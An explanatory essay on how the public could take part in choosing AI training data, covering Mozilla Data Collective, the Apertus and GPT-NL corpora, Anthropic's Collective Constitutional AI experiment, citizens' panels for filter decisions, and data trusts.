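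Mozilla Data Collective officially launched in November 2025 with over 300 datasets, according to Mozilla Foundation's *Mozilla Data Collective Redefines How AI Data Is Created* (2025). By May 2026, 190 organisations were sharing more than 600 datasets on it, including Romansh newspapers from Switzerland and oral histories in Mada, a language of Cameroon. Paid licences became available on 30 July, according to Digital Humanities Now's *Resource*. The uploader receives the whole fee, and the buyer pays the platform another 5%.

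The uploader clicks "approve", but a university department that recorded some Mada speakers doesn't necessarily represent the others. The uploader also has little say in what happens after the sale. A developer could buy the oral histories and then use a quality filter that discards most of them because they don't resemble an encyclopaedia. The licence would need a clause about filtering to prevent that.

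### Corpora built with public money

Apertus, released in September 2025, is a Swiss model from two public universities and the national supercomputing centre. The Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs funds GPT-NL, a model project that the research organisation TNO runs with two public partners. In both countries researchers, not citizens, chose the text, but they published their rules so that outsiders can challenge them. The table compares the two models with Common Pile, a corpus that a group of researchers released in 2025 to test how well openly licensed text could serve as training data.

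| | Apertus | GPT-NL, public part | Common Pile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main rule | Public web text and open datasets, minus sites that opted out | Public-domain text, or a licence that asks for little more than credit | Public-domain or openly licensed text |
| Amount | 15 trillion tokens | About 523 billion tokens, 36 billion of them Dutch | 8 terabytes |
| Languages | Over 1,800 | Dutch, English, German, Danish and Frisian | Mostly English |
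| Performance | Close to the best fully open models of 2025 on multilingual tests | No results published with the corpus | Similar to Meta's first two Llama models of the same size and training cost |

The Apertus team applied websites' opt-outs to old crawls as well as new ones, so a newspaper's block also removed its older articles. The team also filtered out toxic text and personal information. About 40% of the pretraining text was in languages other than English.

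*GPT-NL Public Corpus* (Van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) sets out three tests for a collection. It must be useful to the model, its licence must allow commercial use, and it shouldn't contain a large amount of harmful or biased material. The team runs a sample of each collection through its filters, reads passages close to the cut-offs, and adjusts the cut-offs for that collection. For example, a language filter may score a dialect as less Dutch than the standard language, so a fixed cut-off would remove too much of the dialect.

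The collection then goes through a risk review and can still be rejected. The review also affects how often the text is used in training, since the team generally repeats risky collections less than safe ones. Some of the Dutch archives contain a lot of harmful material. The team kept them for what they record about Dutch culture, and advises other developers to check them before use. Under this policy, the racist pamphlet from a library scan might well be kept, but repeated less often than a set of court rulings.

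### What open licences leave out

GPT-NL's licence rule had a large effect on whose Dutch the model learned. Minutes and papers from municipal councils and other local bodies supply 14.1 billion of the 36 billion Dutch tokens. Together with announcements, other government documents, court judgments and parliamentary papers, they make up about 63% of the Dutch text. Council papers record what residents complained about and how politicians replied, but very little of how people joke, pray or argue at home.

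The team could keep very little ordinary web text. It found 2.8 billion tokens of Dutch web text that appeared to be under one of the Creative Commons licences, which are standard permissions that authors can attach to their work. Many of those licences forbid commercial use or carry other conditions, and on some pages the licence covered only the icons. After strict filtering and checks by hand, 37 million words remained.

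Wikipedia is missing as well. Its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms, and the Dutch team thought a court might treat a trained model as an adaptation. Common Pile accepts such licences, so what counts as "openly licensed" depends on a legal judgement. To replace some of the missing information, the Dutch team turned entries from Wikidata, Wikipedia's sister database, into sentences. It also used software to translate English and Spanish YouTube transcripts into Dutch, and these translations make up 17% of the Dutch text.

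Open text also tends to be old, because copyright expires. Common Corpus, another openly licensed collection, has about 8 billion Dutch tokens, but van Oort and colleagues note that most of its Dutch content is 140 years old. A model that relied on it would learn Dutch opinion on subjects such as women's work and Indonesia mostly from nineteenth-century writers.

GPT-NL dealt with this by adding about 25 billion Dutch tokens licensed from news publishers and other partners. The project will publish a description of that text but not the text itself, so the public can't inspect much of the recent Dutch writing in the corpus. A developer who wants text that is current, legally safe and open to everyone will usually have to compromise on one of the three.

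Common Pile shows that licensed text can produce a competent model. But its models matched ones that Meta released in 2023, and the largest commercial models have improved a lot since then. More licensed text would help, but governments, scientists and programmers publish under open licences far more often than most people do. People who have never heard of Creative Commons are left out by default, even if they would happily have agreed to let their writing be used.

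### A constitution from a thousand Americans

The closest tested precedent for a public vote on a model's values is Collective Constitutional AI, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. For the experiment, members of the public supplied a list of written principles, called a constitution, in place of the usual one put together by Anthropic's staff. During post-training, the model compared pairs of possible answers against this list and learned to give the kind of answer that fit the principles better.

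In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,002 American adults who matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The researchers screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI. Participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and can add their own. Each had to vote on at least 30 statements before adding one, which cut down on duplicates and nonsense. They cast 38,252 votes and contributed 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and unsuitable entries.

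A statement needed more than a simple majority to succeed. Polis groups voters by how they vote, and in this case it found two groups. A statement's score was the estimated share of one group that agreed with it multiplied by the estimated share of the other group that agreed. If 99% of one group and 50% of the other agreed, the score was 0.495. The researchers took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own constitution. This put the cut-off at 0.723, so a statement with 90% support in one group and 80% in the other (0.72) would have narrowly missed it.

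*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process still lets the majority rule. Multiplying the shares reduces this problem, because each large group can come close to blocking a statement, but it does little for a minority too small or scattered to form its own group. The majority did consider the needs of at least one minority here, since the public's list asked for answers accessible to people with disabilities, which Anthropic's list didn't specifically mention.

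The two constitutions shared about half their ideas, but the public's constitution put more emphasis on objectivity and presenting all sides. The researchers trained two models that differed only in which constitution they used. The models did equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and people who compared them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test. It matched the political opinions of every group of Americans slightly less well, probably because it gave opinions less often.

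Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how closely the model followed the public's principles, and *C3AI* (2025) points out that nobody had yet tested whether a model trained this way follows any particular principle.

### From a constitution to a corpus

Both models had the same pretraining data, so the experiment did not directly test ways of choosing a corpus. Participants' ideas about data were outside its scope. For example, the researchers removed a proposal that the AI should be up to date with current events, because a constitution cannot teach a model recent news.

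Post-training suited the experiment because it can use a principle almost as written. The researchers reworded "AI should be respectful" as "Choose the response that is most respectful", which the model could apply to any two answers. Applying a principle to a corpus takes several more steps. If a panel votes that a model shouldn't learn from hateful text, someone has to define "hateful", label examples, train a classifier, choose a cut-off, and then check whose harmless writing the classifier removes. Measuring the decision's effect on the model would require a new pretraining run, and post-training might hide that effect.

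People may also choose the wrong data for the chatbot behaviour they want. Most would probably like a chatbot to be less abusive, and might vote to delete all abusive text from its training data. Experiments on small models suggest that this can make a model worse at recognising abuse and, after further training, more willing to help with harmful requests. Voters would need to hear that evidence first, which is a reason to use a panel that meets and deliberates rather than a quick online poll.

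### What a citizens' panel could decide

A citizens' panel, sometimes called a citizens' jury or assembly, is a group of randomly chosen residents who hear evidence, question experts and make recommendations. Nobody has yet used one at scale to set the rules for filtering training data. Such a panel could make some of the decisions well but would be unable to make others.

| Decision | Could a panel make it? |
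|---|---|
| Definitions | Yes, such as whether a historian's quotation of a slur counts as hateful |
| Cut-offs | Yes, if engineers present a few tested options |
| Sources | Yes, for types of source and the largest websites |
| Appeals | Yes, for groups or site owners who think a filter treats them unfairly |
| Individual documents | Only a sample |
| Text extraction and removal of copies | No, though it could ask for the effects to be measured |
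| Whether a factual claim is true | No, this needs expertise |
| Illegal material | No, the law already decides, and few people may look at it |

Choosing a cut-off often requires a judgment that people without technical expertise can make. In the earlier example, moving to the strict filter removed about six more harmless documents for each additional abusive one. Engineers can calculate that ratio, but a nurse or a bus driver can judge as well as an engineer whether the trade is worth making, particularly after reading some of the documents.

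The panel could check the result by reading a small sample. Suppose its members read 1,000 documents chosen at random from those a filter had removed, and judged that 200 should have stayed. The true share of wrongly removed documents would then probably be between 17.5% and 22.5%, whether the filter had removed a million documents or a billion. Ten members could read 100 documents each. They would need separate samples for small groups, since a random thousand might contain only one or two pages in Welsh. Reading samples is already normal practice. The Dutch team does it, and China's 2024 rules required it, though Chinese officials had decided in advance what counted as unacceptable.

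Appeals would take effect more slowly than in a court, because a site owner who won could get her pages into the next corpus but not into an existing model. To appeal, she would need to know that a filter had excluded her pages, so developers would have to offer a way to look up a web address.

Random selection makes a panel harder to capture than an open call, because an organised group can't choose to attend. The organisers still have a lot of influence, since they pick the experts and write the options. In Anthropic's experiment, the researchers supplied 21 opening statements, decided which contributions were irrelevant and chose the scoring rule. They published the votes and their code, so others can try a different rule. A panel would also need limits on its power. Otherwise a majority could vote to remove a religious minority's writing, which would make the corpus worse even though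 the process was democratic.

The law professor Martin Skladany has proposed a much broader rule, a ban on training AI with data about human weaknesses. A system trained on data about what makes people lonely, vain or prone to gambling could exploit them. But the ban would be very hard to define, because novels, medical advice and most history are about human weakness. It could also make models less useful, since a model trained on nothing about addiction would be little help to someone with an addiction. A panel could agree more easily on a narrower rule, such as excluding records of which adverts worked on which individuals. Rules on what a company may do with a model might deal with manipulation more directly.

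### Commons and data trusts

A panel that meets once can't manage a corpus for years. Tarkowski and Warso (2024), in *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, written for the think tank Open Future, suggest treating datasets as a commons, a resource that a community manages by agreed rules. They give six principles:

1. share as much as possible, with necessary restrictions
2. document where the data came from
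3. respect the choices of the people who created the data or are described in it
4. protect the commons, including by getting those who profit from it to give something back
5. maintain the quality of the data
6. establish a trusted institution and involve the community

The first and fourth principles can conflict, because anyone can use a fully open corpus, and the companies with the most computing power can do the most with it. Tarkowski and Warso therefore allow for restricted access in some cases. They also cite Wikimedia's paid service for large commercial users, which brings in money while the encyclopaedia stays free to read. The sixth principle matters most for public participation, but it leaves open who the community is, which is the hardest part. A Māori broadcaster can say which tribes it answers to, but the community is much less obvious for a corpus drawn from millions of websites.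 Tarkowski and Warso say only that "community" may have to be understood loosely.

A data trust is one possible form for the trusted institution. Members give trustees certain rights in their data, and the trustees must manage those rights in the members' interest. Suppose 20,000 Welsh-language bloggers joined one. The trustees could sell a developer a single licence and insist that it report what share of the blogs its filters removed, terms that no blogger could get alone. A trust would work best for material that developers can't find elsewhere, such as private recordings or unpublished archives. If the blogs are already in Common Crawl and a court allows companies to train on them without permission, the trustees have little to bargain with. Trustees could also lose touch with their members.

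### Reaching the largest models

The biggest companies don't have to use what any of these arrangements produce. GPT-NL's 36 billion public Dutch tokens equal 0.6% of the number used to pretrain Olmo 3, and a commercial developer could ignore them. Mozilla Data Collective's founder told SiliconANGLE that the collective doesn't necessarily aim to compete with the large data brokers.

Public choices could spread more easily through tools, such as filters, than through text. Hugging Face's educational filter spread to other corpora and languages because it was free and improved test scores. If Dutch or Swahili speakers built a good filter for their language, other developers might adopt it to save work. A little participation in Common Crawl could also have a large effect, because so many corpora start there. If speakers persuade Common Crawl to crawl a website, that site becomes available to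 every developer who uses the archive, although each developer's filters could still remove it.

Governments have some leverage as buyers. A city that wants a chatbot for its residents could ask bidders to show how their filters treat the local dialect, or to accept a panel's definition of hateful text for that product. A supplier would probably meet such a request in post-training if it could, because one city's contract wouldn't pay for a new corpus. Several large buyers asking for the same thing would have a better chance of getting one.

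Companies can also involve the public voluntarily, as Anthropic did for its public constitution. Anthropic set the terms of that experiment and had no obligation to use the result in its products. A panel may still give useful advice when a developer can quietly drop its decisions, but its members should know the developer can do this before they agree to take part.
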